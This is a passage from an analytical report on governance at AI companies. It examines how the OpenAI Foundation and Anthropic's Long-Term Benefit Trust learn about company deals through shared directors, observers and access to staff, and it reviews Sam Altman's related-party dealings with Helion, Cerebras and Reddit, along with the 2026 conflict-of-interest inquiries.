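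Fried and Reiter found only three companies with both outside investors and a mission sharply opposed to investors' interests: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. At Anthropic, a large enough majority of stockholders can override the mission's guardians. At Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, they argue, the guardians caused "double trouble" because they hurt or endangered investors and also achieved the opposite of what they wanted. The Ben & Jerry's board tried to end sales in the West Bank, but its attempt led to the sales becoming permanent. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 at least partly over safety, but he returned, and several of the staff most concerned with safety later left. Fried and Reiter also doubt that one cautious company does much good, since less cautious competitors can take up whatever it gives up. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration linked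 to one of these disputes.

The argument about harm to the mission is stronger than the one about harm to investors. A safer product might justify investors' losses, but a board that harms its own cause has no such justification. The argument about the mission is also hard to dispute in the case of Ben & Jerry's, where the directors had a specific aim and clearly failed to achieve it.

The evidence of harm to investors is weaker. Fried and Reiter write that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but Unilever also published disappointing results then, and the headline of the news story they cite attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. They also mention that Unilever's chief executive resigned, which another headline they cite links to the "GSK debacle", his failed attempt to buy a large consumer health business. The boycott surely cost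 Unilever something, but these figures don't show how much. OpenAI's investors came close to disaster. The company was worth $80 billion to $90 billion around the time of the dismissal. Two years later, the Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, according to Not For Private Gain, which values the whole company at $500 billion.

Other scholars judge the 2023 dismissal differently. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* argues that if the directors were worried about their growing inability to supervise Altman, they acted responsibly and fulfilled their duties. OpenAI had warned investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", so on this view investors had already accepted the risk. But this argument defends the directors' reasons for dismissing Altman more than the way they did it, and they could have done their duty with much better preparation.

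It is also unclear whether the directors in either case had too much power. OpenAI's board could dismiss Altman but had no control over Microsoft's offer to hire the staff. The Ben & Jerry's board could object to a trademark deal but couldn't stop Unilever from completing one. Fried and Reiter themselves suggest that the Ben & Jerry's directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power. If so, a precise list of reserved matters might have prevented the worst of the conflict by showing both sides in advance who had the final say. Fried and Reiter also consider it possible that the directors cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding, in which case a list would not have helped.

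A precise list of deals that need approval would also limit a mission board's ability to expand its mission. Fried and Reiter argue that the Israeli-Palestinian conflict was outside the company's historical social mission, which focused on matters such as sustainability and farm hormones. The directors could answer that the company's articles also include eliminating injustices in "international communities". That wording is broad enough to support either reading, and a mission to benefit "all of humanity" is broader still. A rule that the board must approve computing commitments above $2 billion leaves much less to argue about and gives directors no say over unrelated causes.

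Two companies are too few to show how often mission boards cause this kind of damage, and one of them went two decades without a public crisis. Fried and Reiter don't claim that guardians always fail, and they say they don't know whether OpenAI's are good for society. They think another crisis at OpenAI is unlikely in the short run, partly because its new directors were presumably chosen to behave differently from their predecessors. That should reassure investors, but such directors may be slower to refuse a contract that threatens the mission.

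## Shared directors, observers and access to staff

A mission board can make little use of a right to approve a deal if it doesn't know the deal is coming. Boards usually learn about deals from executives, but the OpenAI Foundation has three other ways to find out. Most of its directors also sit on the PBC's board, the other two attend that board's meetings as observers, and the Foundation has a contractual right of access to the PBC's staff. Anthropic's trustees are a separate body from the company's board and rely mainly on the directors they elect for this information.

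### Directors who sit on both boards

Nine directors sit on both boards. Bret Taylor chairs both, and the other eight are Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez and Robin Vince. OpenAI says it shares directors so that the mission and commercial success advance together, and "to avoid fragmented governance". The dispute between Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board showed that fragmented governance is a reasonable worry.

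Vélez and Vince joined in July 2026. Vélez founded the digital bank Nubank, and Vince runs the bank BNY and was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, connects the appointments with a stock market listing that OpenAI may attempt as early as 2027. The two bankers are also useful to a board that has to understand very large financing contracts, because a banker is more likely than most directors to ask what happens to a twenty-year lease if revenue falls short for a year.

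The MOU required slightly more separation. Under paragraph 14, at least one current Foundation director besides the SSC's chair had to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year of the recapitalization. The chair, Zico Kolter, runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. In August 2026 he was still the only Foundation director without a vote on the PBC's board, as Inside Philanthropy noted. On 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its own board and to the SSC, and made him a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He has since evaluated advanced models for the US government.

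OpenAI had written that a second Foundation director would "transition" to this role, which suggested that someone would leave the PBC's board. A director who had served on that board would have known the company's existing contracts well. Christiano has to learn about them from others, but he has no past votes to defend. He also seems willing to disagree with his colleagues. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that his appointment met the MOU's requirement but calls it the bare minimum.

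If all eleven of the Foundation's directors vote, a majority is six, so Kolter and Christiano would need at least four of the nine shared directors to vote with them for the Foundation to refuse anything.

Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they learn of any deal that comes before it. This overlap doesn't help them learn of a deal that executives keep to themselves. Altman, the only executive among the nine directors, is the most likely to know about such a deal, but he is also the person the mission board most needs to check.

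### Serving two duties

Suppose the fictional company shares most of its directors with its mission board. At ten o'clock they meet as the company's board and approve the $40 billion contract, after weighing growth, the stockholders' return and the mission. At eleven they meet as the mission board, which has to consider only the mission. One of them should now ask whether the contract will make a safety delay unaffordable, but quite possibly nobody will, because the question would reopen a decision they made an hour earlier.

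Under Delaware law, directors who serve two companies owe each one the same duties as any other director. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), two directors of the manufacturer UOP also sat on the board of its majority owner, Signal. Their study for Signal, which used UOP's information, concluded that buying out the minority stockholders would be a good investment at up to $24 a share. Signal paid $21, and UOP's outside directors never saw the study. The Delaware Supreme Court held that Signal had treated the minority stockholders unfairly.

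The shared directors in that case kept the parent very well informed, but the parent used the information to profit at the expense of the subsidiary's other owners. A foundation that used such information to protect a mission would have a much better defense, especially if the company had told investors about the mission before they bought shares.

Shared directors can usually also pass the company's confidential information to colleagues who sit only on the parent's board. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Delaware Court of Chancery wrote that a stockholder whose representative serves as a director can generally expect the same information as that director. The Foundation chooses all of the PBC's directors, so it has a strong claim that they serve as its representatives. A written agreement would still help, because a cautious company lawyer might otherwise tell directors to say nothing.

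Paragraph 21 of the MOU tries to address the conflict of duties by requiring shared directors to take a yearly course on what they owe to each board, taught by the PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The course may remind directors which board they are on, but it gives them no facts about contracts, and the compliance officer works for the company that the Foundation is supposed to oversee. The Foundation would probably gain more from a regular meeting without Altman, at which its directors consider only how the PBC's new commitments affect the mission.

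### What an observer sees

A *board observer* attends meetings and receives papers but cannot vote. As observers, Kolter and Christiano don't have the shared directors' problem, because they owe a director's duties only to the Foundation. When they listen to a discussion of a lease, they are free to consider only its effect on the mission.

Paragraph 10 of the MOU lets Kolter, the SSC's chair, attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees. He also receives "all information regularly shared" with the board, plus any additional information it gets about AI safety and security. Start-ups often make investors' observers leave the room while lawyers give advice. The MOU gives Kolter "full observation rights" and mentions no such exception, so his position is stronger than usual.

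Paragraph 10 still leaves some gaps. Suppose the finance chief sends the PBC's directors a memo between meetings about how the company will pay for the $40 billion contract. The memo isn't part of the board's regular papers, and the finance chief considers it a financial matter. Paragraph 10 doesn't clearly entitle Kolter to a copy, even if the minimum payments described in the memo would later prevent the company from delaying a model. Someone at the company has to decide which papers relate to safety, and that person may not see the connection.

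The paragraph also covers information that the board receives, but it doesn't mention papers that go only to a committee. So Kolter could attend a committee's discussion of a contract that he hadn't been able to read. The paragraph applies only to the SSC's chair. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would be an observer, but it didn't say which papers he would receive.

The most serious limit is that some deals never come before the PBC's board. If the chief executive signs a deal alone, or describes a negotiation as an "infrastructure update", an observer learns as little as the directors do. He may be worse off, because a director who distrusts a summary can demand the company's records under section 220 and an observer cannot. The MOU could have avoided much of this problem by giving Kolter access to a list of the company's commitments as well as its board papers.

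### Access to the company's staff

The people who negotiate a contract know about it before any board does. Paragraph 13 of the MOU requires the PBC to sign a Support and Services Agreement with the Foundation. The PBC must provide, free of charge, the services and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, including employees' time, research, AI models and operational support. Only the Foundation can agree to end the arrangement.

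If the two sides disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. This is unusually favorable to a parent, which would have to justify its request under section 220.

It is less clear that paragraph 13 covers questions about contracts. It lists research, intellectual property, products and "programmatic support", which would suit a charity that wants engineers to help with its grants. The company could argue that its agreement with a chip supplier is none of these. The Foundation could reply that the paragraph also covers access to personnel, and that the Foundation's mission includes overseeing the PBC. Delaware News describes a parallel commitment to the state's attorney general that includes "access to employees of the PBC". The Foundation has the better argument, mainly because its own board decides what it reasonably needs.

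But nine of the people who would make that decision also sit on the PBC's board, so they would have to overrule the company they help run. Kolter and Christiano couldn't make the decision alone, and they would also find it hard to go to court. Under the MOU, disputes about its terms go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but the only parties to the MOU are the Attorney General of California and the nonprofit. An individual director who wanted to enforce paragraph 13 would first have to persuade one of them.

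Employees may also be reluctant to speak. The company pays them and gives them shares, and executives decide on their promotions. Even senior OpenAI executives hesitated before complaining to the board about Altman in 2023. Routine questions from the Foundation would help, because an employee takes less risk by answering one than by volunteering a complaint.

Four events at the fictional company show what each channel would pick up:

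| Event | Shared directors | Observer | Access to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive brings a finished contract to the company's board | Learn of it with the other directors | Hears the discussion and probably gets the papers | Can question the negotiators |
| He signs a contract alone | Learn nothing | Learns nothing | The finance team knows, if someone asks |
| Staff drop a supplier that would have let the company postpone payments | Learn nothing | Learns nothing | The purchasing team knows, if someone asks about alternatives |
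| A team skips a safety test and doesn't report it | Learn nothing | Learns nothing | A member of the team might say so |

Of the three, only access to staff can turn up facts that the company's board doesn't have, but someone has to ask the right question. The mission board could question the same few people every month, for example asking the finance chief what they have agreed to pay since the last report and the head of sales what they have promised to deliver, so that nobody needs to suspect anything before asking.

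### How much distance helps

Many Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, belong to foundations. Some of these foundations share most of their directors with the company, while others stay largely separate from it. Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen studied these differences in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), which covers 113 foundation-owned Danish companies between 2003 and 2008.

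Hansmann and Thomsen combined several signs of separation between a company and its foundation, such as how few people sat on both boards, into a measure they called managerial distance. Companies at a greater distance from their foundations performed better financially. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that the directors of a distant foundation behave like owners and judge the company's managers by results, whereas directors who help to run the business find it harder to judge it objectively.

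The study is evidence against OpenAI's heavy overlap, but it may not show that distance improves performance. A successful company may grow large enough to need a separate board of experienced business people, so good results could create the distance. A foundation may also move closer when its company is in trouble, which would make close foundations look bad because of problems they didn't cause. The study also measures financial performance, and a distant foundation might get excellent profits from a company that was neglecting its mission, and would take longer to notice the neglect.

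The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls about three-quarters of Novo Nordisk's votes, became more involved in the company's governance in 2025. In May, after the share price had fallen sharply, the company announced that its chief executive would leave. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had once run the company, joined its board as an observer. By October the board wanted to add some new members and keep most of the old ones, but the foundation wanted a much larger change. Seven directors, including the chair, Helge Lund, stepped down, and in November the shareholders elected Sørensen to lead the board.

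Sørensen had no vote as an observer, but the directors all knew that his foundation could replace them. He also knew the industry well enough to judge what he heard. Observers with neither advantage would have much less influence. Fried and Reiter point out that the foundation's mission fits well with investors' interests, so the dispute was about how to run a business, not about sacrificing profit for a cause. If the OpenAI Foundation removed most of the PBC's directors to slow down a product, it should expect far more resistance from investors and staff, and it would be removing most of its own board members from the PBC's board.

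### What nominees report back

Tata Sons is the holding company of the Tata group, one of India's largest businesses. A group of charities, the Tata Trusts, owns about two-thirds of Tata Sons and nominates some of its directors. In September 2025 the trustees split over whether one nominee, the former civil servant Vijay Singh, should stay on the company's board. He stepped down after four trustees opposed him. According to Indian press reports, the four complained that the nominees told them too little about what the Tata Sons board discussed.

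The Trusts' chair, Noel Tata, was also a director of Tata Sons, so he was well informed, while several of his fellow trustees felt uninformed. Two nominees can attend every meeting of a company's board without the mission board as a whole learning anything, unless someone has a duty to report to it. The dispute became serious enough that senior government ministers met the two sides in October.

Nominees have some good reasons for saying little. They owe duties to the company on whose board they sit, and Tata Sons controls several listed businesses, so a careless report could spread information that affects share prices. Trustees can also demand too much. Tata Sons removed Cyrus Mistry as its chairman in 2016, and India's Supreme Court upheld the removal in 2021. Mistry complained that two nominees had once left a board meeting for almost an hour to get instructions from Ratan Tata, who chaired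 the Trusts at the time. If his account was accurate, the nominees had stopped using their own judgment and had wasted the other directors' time.

A short written rule could prevent both problems. Within a week of each meeting, it might require nominees to send all trustees a confidential note listing any reserved matters and any new commitments above a certain size. The trustees could ask questions, but the nominees would remain free to vote as they thought best.

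### Anthropic's trustees and the directors they elect

Like the Tata trustees, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors and then has to find out what they know. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trustees have no financial stake so that they can balance the public's interests with those of stockholders. At first the trust could elect one of five directors, and this was to rise to two and then three, a majority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

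The trust can now elect four of the seven directors on Anthropic's board. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the trustees as of October 2026: Neil "Buddy" Shah, head of a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. A fifth place was empty. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely, and choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Zinner adds that one of the four directorships needs an additional approval.

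The trust also has a board majority only if the trustees fill the seats it elects. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter before its stock market listing, lists three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. The fourth trust-elected director had resigned in May, and the trustees hadn't replaced him by 7 October. If the board had split three to three, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally have broken the tie. So for more than four months, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the rest of the board on a contract he favored.

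Anthropic also has to give the trust advance notice of certain actions. The examples loops gives are transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Both would matter greatly to the mission, but neither example covers a computing contract or a promised launch date. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German-language version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a trust that can stop company decisions. In loops's account, the trust would presumably have to do so through its directors. Advance notice would then help the trustees only if they could reach and persuade those directors before the board voted.

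Anthropic says the trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders, which gives them another chance to hear about plans. By Adams and Ferreira's reasoning, executives should talk fairly freely to advisers who can't veto a particular deal. But the trustees can also remove four directors, so executives may still be careful about what they tell the trustees.

How much the directors elected by the trust report back to it is unknown. They owe their duties to Anthropic, not to the trustees, and as of early October the company had not published the trust agreement or a separate voting agreement to which the trust is apparently a party. As loops points out, the voting agreement could even restrict whom the trust may elect. He argues that the public has an interest in knowing who controls such a powerful technology. Publishing the trustees' right to information would do no obvious harm, though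 a company may reasonably keep some terms private while it negotiates with investors.

### What the listing documents disclose

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave its trustees a source of information that doesn't depend on what executives choose to tell them. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its finances and major obligations, and can be sued if it misstates them. According to Zinner, the final prospectus shows roughly $900 billion of contractual commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after 30 September.

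Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. At that rate it would take in about $67 billion a year, slightly less than it has to pay under these contracts. But Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, and its revenue is growing quickly, so it is in no immediate danger. A trustee who wanted to know whether the company could afford to hold back a model for six months could still start with these figures.

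The prospectus also says that the chip makers and cloud companies that supply Anthropic hold mostly non-voting shares, but that their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner notes that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

These documents come out after executives have signed the contracts. Listed American companies have to report an important new agreement within four business days if it falls outside their ordinary business, but an AI developer can argue that renting computers is part of its ordinary business. The trustees can use the filings to check whether they heard about past commitments in time, but they still need the directors or the staff to tell them about upcoming ones.

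### Who can overrule the trust

From the beginning, Anthropic let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The lawyers who explained the design in 2023 called this "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders from the trustees. Anthropic could hardly know whether an untested body would use its power well. Fried and Reiter think the override may help explain why the company has avoided a crisis like OpenAI's, but they say it also makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

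*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that outsiders can't judge the trust without knowing how large a majority of stockholders is needed to overrule it. The unofficial reference site Longterm Wiki reports in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that, before November 2025, one of two ways to do this required 75% of most voting stock. That share would be very hard to assemble if the stock was widely scattered, but if a few large investors held it, the trustees would have to worry about every decision that cost those investors money.

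The listing changed who holds the votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters and is held by a company owned by the seven co-founders. That vote is enough to elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

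On this reading, the override no longer mainly protects outside investors. The founders include Dario Amodei and the company's president, Daniela Amodei, who are among the executives the trust is supposed to watch. They would need the employees' support, but OpenAI's staff, who also had shares at stake, overwhelmingly supported Altman in 2023. The founders may be better guardians of the mission than investors. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake in Anthropic, and the Class F share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it, while the trust's power to elect directors has no such expiry condition.

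Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks designed for good corporate governance and not for AI safety. The current trustees' careers in health, security, economics and physics partly support this view, though Anthropic says it chooses trustees for a range of expertise that includes AI safety. OpenAI's two observers could probably tell from a technical report that a safety test was inadequate. Anthropic's trustees might need their own expert to reach the same conclusion from the same report.

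## Deals in which executives have a personal stake

A *related-party deal* is a contract between the company and a business in which one of the company's executives or directors has a personal stake. An executive with such a stake may gain from terms that are bad for the company, and often knows more about both businesses than anyone who could check the deal. A mission board that gets its information from directors, observers or staff usually assumes that the executives negotiating a contract want good terms for the company, and in a related-party deal that assumption may be wrong.

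Suppose the chief executive of the fictional company owns 10% of a chip start-up worth $4 billion. He arranges for the company to buy $10 billion of the start-up's chips. Investors then value the start-up at $12 billion, which raises his stake from $400 million to $1.2 billion. If he owned 1% of the company and it paid $1 billion too much for the chips, the overpayment would cost him only $10 million.

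A personal stake also gives him more reason to keep quiet. In the earlier example based on Adams and Ferreira's model, he disclosed a deal only if the chance of a veto was below 30%. If his stake triples what he would lose from a veto, the limit falls to 10%.

Banning such deals would be simple, but it would also block good ones. An executive who has backed a supplier for years may know that its product works well, and if a chief executive has invested as widely as Altman, a ban would rule out many useful partners. Companies therefore usually allow these deals and try to control how they are made.

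### Six steps

At the fictional company, a sound procedure would work like this:

1. Every year, and whenever something changes, executives and directors declare their shares, fund interests, board seats and loans, along with the holdings of close relatives.
2. The legal staff compare these declarations with a list of current and possible suppliers, customers and investments. They don't wait for the chief executive to notice a match, since he may not know that the purchasing team is talking to a company he owns through a fund.
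3. Before negotiations start, he tells the directors who have no interest in the deal what he owns, what it might be worth afterward and who first suggested the deal.
4. He then recuses himself, which means that he stays out of the negotiation as well as the vote. He can answer written questions about the supplier.
5. The disinterested directors compare the offer with others, and hire their own adviser if the deal is large.
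6. The company records what he disclosed and when, which alternatives the directors saw, and the final terms. Any later amendment goes through the same steps.

Recusal is difficult for a chief executive because the people who take over the negotiation usually report to him. They know that the start-up is his and that he decides on their promotions. The directors can reduce this problem by choosing the negotiator themselves and having that person report to them until the deal is finished.

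### What the chief executive has to tell the board

A board may know that its chief executive has an interest in a deal without knowing how large that interest is. In 2015 John Haley, who ran the consulting firm Towers Watson, was negotiating its merger with the insurance broker Willis. His directors knew that he would lead the combined company and would probably earn more. According to a later lawsuit, they did not know that a large Willis shareholder had shown him a pay proposal under which he could earn about five times as much. When Towers Watson's stockholders objected to the merger terms, Haley renegotiated them.

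The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit, but a divided Delaware Supreme Court revived it in *City of Fort Myers v. Haley* (2020). The majority found that the stockholders had adequately alleged that a reasonable director would have considered the undisclosed interest significant in evaluating the deal. If the directors had known about the proposal, they could have supervised Haley more closely or sent someone else to renegotiate. The parties later settled, so the allegations never went to trial.

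Section 144 of Delaware's corporation statute, which the legislature rewrote in March 2025, gives executives a reason to disclose. A court cannot undo a deal or award damages against directors or officers because of their personal interest if any one of these conditions is met:

- The board or a committee knows the material facts, and a majority of its disinterested directors approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence.
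- The disinterested stockholders approve it in an informed and uncoerced vote.
- The deal is fair to the corporation and its stockholders.

The material facts in the first condition now expressly include the executive's part in initiating, negotiating or approving the deal. If most of the directors have an interest in the deal, a committee of at least two directors without one must approve the deal or recommend its approval.

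Section 144's protection is optional, and an executive who disclosed nothing can still defend a deal as fair. The section also does little to help a mission board that sits above the company signing the deal. At OpenAI, if the public benefit corporation (PBC) signed the contract, the disclosure would go to the PBC's board. A chip contract at a fair price could also satisfy section 144 even if its minimum payments later made a safety delay unaffordable.

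Federal tax law adds a penalty when a public charity gives an insider more than it gets back. The difference is called an *excess benefit*. If a charity pays its president $12 million for a building worth $9 million, the excess is $3 million. The president must return the excess with interest and pay a tax of 25% of it, or $750,000. If he doesn't return it in time, he owes a further 200%, or $6 million. Managers who knowingly approved the purchase can owe 10% of the excess, up to a total of $20,000. The law presumes that a price was reasonable if people without a conflict of interest approved it in advance, relied on comparable prices and promptly recorded their reasons.

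These rules also treat a business as an insider if the charity's insiders and their families together hold more than 35% of its votes. GeekWire reports that Altman owns roughly a third of Helion, a nuclear fusion company. Brockman, who sat on the nonprofit's board until 2023, has also invested in it, so their combined share of the votes could be above or below 35%. It is also unclear whether the rules cover the PBC's deals. They apply to benefits a charity provides through a company it controls, and controlling a stock corporation means holding more than half of its stock by vote or value. The Foundation had only 26% of the PBC's equity at closing, but it alone appoints the directors.

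### What paragraph 16 promises

In paragraph 16 of its MOU with the California Attorney General, OpenAI promised "robust" conflict of interest policies and an Audit & Risk Committee made up entirely of independent directors. The paragraph doesn't specify what the policies must contain, and it doesn't require OpenAI to publish them or to report conflicts to the Foundation. The committee belongs to the PBC, whose board also decides which directors count as independent.

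The Foundation has some ways around these limits. As chair of the SSC, Kolter can attend the audit committee's meetings. If the PBC puts its conflict rules in its Corporate Governance Guidelines, it can't weaken them without the Foundation's written approval, because paragraph 7 covers changes to those guidelines but would not cover changes to a separate policy.

### The OpenAI Startup Fund

OpenAI launched its Startup Fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies. Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024) describes an unusual structure in which OpenAI marketed the fund much like a corporate venture arm, but Altman owned it, raised its money from outside investors and made the investment decisions.

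A regulatory filing of 29 March 2024 removed Altman as the fund's owner, and Ian Hathaway, a partner in the fund since its launch, took over its management. When the news came out, OpenAI said the structure had been temporary and that Altman had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund, according to Quartz. In May, Toner said publicly that Altman had claimed to have no financial interest in OpenAI without telling the board that he owned the fund, as Meyer (2024) reports in *Sam Altman’s reputation gets dragged further into the mud*. In the reply Meyer quotes, OpenAI said it was disappointed that she was revisiting these issues and pointed to the WilmerHale review, but did not mention the fund.

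Toner and OpenAI could both be right. Altman may have had no right to the fund's profits, but he still decided which start-ups received its money, and he could have used that power to help companies or people he favored. A declaration limited to financial interests would not have disclosed his role, so executives should also have to declare what they control.

### Talks with Helion

Altman first invested in Helion in 2015, put in another $375 million in 2021, and chaired its board until March 2026. Helion has no revenue and has not yet shown that fusion can produce commercial power, but OpenAI expects to need enormous amounts of electricity.

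Altman testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and that he vouched for it as a good deal (Reuters, *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies*, 2026). The directors knew he had a stake in Helion. Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified that Altman and Brockman had both disclosed their investments, though the talk of a deal still concerned her (account quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*). In 2024 OpenAI signed an agreement that gave it the opportunity to buy power from Helion later. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it.

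Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked what this recusal covered in practice. Altman answered that it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". By that definition, he could suggest a deal and recommend it to the board before stepping aside. He also testified that he spends a huge percentage of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing, and he did this work while chairing Helion's board. Even if he had recused himself completely from the Helion talks, he could still have dealt with competing energy suppliers, and whether OpenAI signed with them could affect how much it needed Helion.

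The conflict became more serious when Altman proposed that OpenAI invest in Helion directly. Business Today (2026) reports that OpenAI was to contribute about $500 million to a $1 billion funding round that would value Helion at around $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. That price would have raised the paper value of Altman's stake from about $1.65 billion at the end of 2025 to roughly $10 billion. Even if OpenAI lost its $500 million, he could have gained many times that amount.

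A letter from the House Oversight Committee (2026) cites Wall Street Journal reporting that the proposal unnerved some employees, who avoided an internal chat channel about it because they worried that their messages might end up in court. The people the directors most needed to hear from were therefore reluctant to put their views in writing.

OpenAI refused to invest in Helion but obtained rights to buy up to 50 gigawatts of its electricity by 2035, according to Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026), which summarizes the Journal's reporting. The refusal suggests someone at OpenAI could say no to Altman, though the summary doesn't specify who refused or whether his conflict of interest was the reason. The electricity rights may still have benefited him, since Helion reportedly used them to attract other investors. Altman testified that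 he knew of a second agreement in March 2026 but not its details.

OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies, as Wegmann, Ramkumar and Jin (2026) report in *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*. Helion said that Altman had recused himself from a potential deal. The record on Helion mostly supports Taylor, because OpenAI's directors knew about Altman's stake years before the funding proposal.

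His description fits less well with Altman's talks with Stoke Space, a rocket maker in which Altman's family office has invested. In 2025 Altman proposed that OpenAI buy the company or a controlling stake in it, as part of a plan to build data centers in space. The talks ended without a deal. Oninvest's *Some OpenAI shareholders ponder replacing Altman ahead of IPO* cites the Journal's report that some OpenAI directors did not know about them. A board needs to know before an executive proposes a deal with a business he partly owns, even though executives rarely report every early conversation.

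### Cerebras, Reddit and the total

In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to take 750 megawatts of computing from the chip maker Cerebras through 2028. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) put the deal's value at more than $10 billion. Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*, which analyzes Cerebras's listing documents, puts it at $20 billion and also reports a $1 billion loan and warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. A board that approved the first version of such a deal would also need to see the later terms.

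Altman's investment in Cerebras was already public when OpenAI announced the contract, and The Decoder mentioned it in its coverage. Reuters put the stake at $3.2 million. It reported that Altman said he had recused himself from key discussions with companies in which he had invested, but did not say who negotiated or approved the Cerebras contract.

The court document behind these figures gives the value of his holdings on 31 December 2025, two weeks before OpenAI announced the contract. A customer as large as OpenAI can make a chip maker worth much more, so the directors should have asked what the stake might be worth after the deal, even though $3.2 million may be too little to affect the judgment of someone with billions of dollars.

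Altman took a more active part in OpenAI's May 2024 content agreement with Reddit, whose shares he owned. His shares were worth more than $600 million when Reddit went public that March, and he had sold them by the end of 2025. Molo said that Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations. Altman replied that other people were in the room, that the board was to approve any final terms, and that this was a "standard corporate recusal". He also said that the $200 million deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he had the most context.

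The board may have made a reasonable choice, but calling it a "recusal" is misleading because Altman helped negotiate the deal. Calling it an exception would have been clearer, and the directors could then have recorded why they needed him and who was watching his negotiations.

The court document lists nine companies that Altman had invested in and that had done business with OpenAI. His three largest stakes at the end of 2025 were about $1.7 billion in Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on aging. The total of more than $2 billion is the value of his investments, not his gains from OpenAI's business. Stripe handles payments for so many companies that OpenAI's business probably made little difference to its value. An electricity agreement could matter far more to Helion, which has no revenue.

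Altman holds no OpenAI shares directly, but he acknowledged at trial that he has an indirect stake through the start-up incubator Y Combinator. This gives him less reason to put OpenAI's profits ahead of its mission, but it also means he bears little of the cost if OpenAI overpays one of his other companies. Altman's lawyers accused Molo of making "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew. The court dismissed Musk's case because it was filed too late, so it never ruled on the self-dealing claims.

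### The 2026 inquiries

On 8 May 2026 James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman about possible conflicts of interest. The committee said it was investigating whether money from nonprofits had artificially raised the value of companies in which those nonprofits' executives held stakes. It set a deadline of 22 May for a briefing and all documents since 2015 about OpenAI's conflict policies and the audit committee that reviews conflicts.

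Those documents would help test Taylor's 2024 claim that a "fully independent audit committee" reviews every potential conflict involving directors and officers (Quartz). Wieder's *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* notes that OpenAI has never disclosed the committee's findings. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee reviewed the Cerebras contract or the talks with Stoke Space, or what it decided.

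Four days after Comer's letter, ten Republican state attorneys general, led by Montana's, wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing", according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. They asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's listing documents closely, since state pension funds would probably have to buy the shares through index funds. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reports that they wanted conflicts of interest and executives' transactions disclosed publicly. The letter did not open an investigation by the states. A separate multistate investigation, which became public in June, concerns possible harm to ChatGPT's users, according to PBS.

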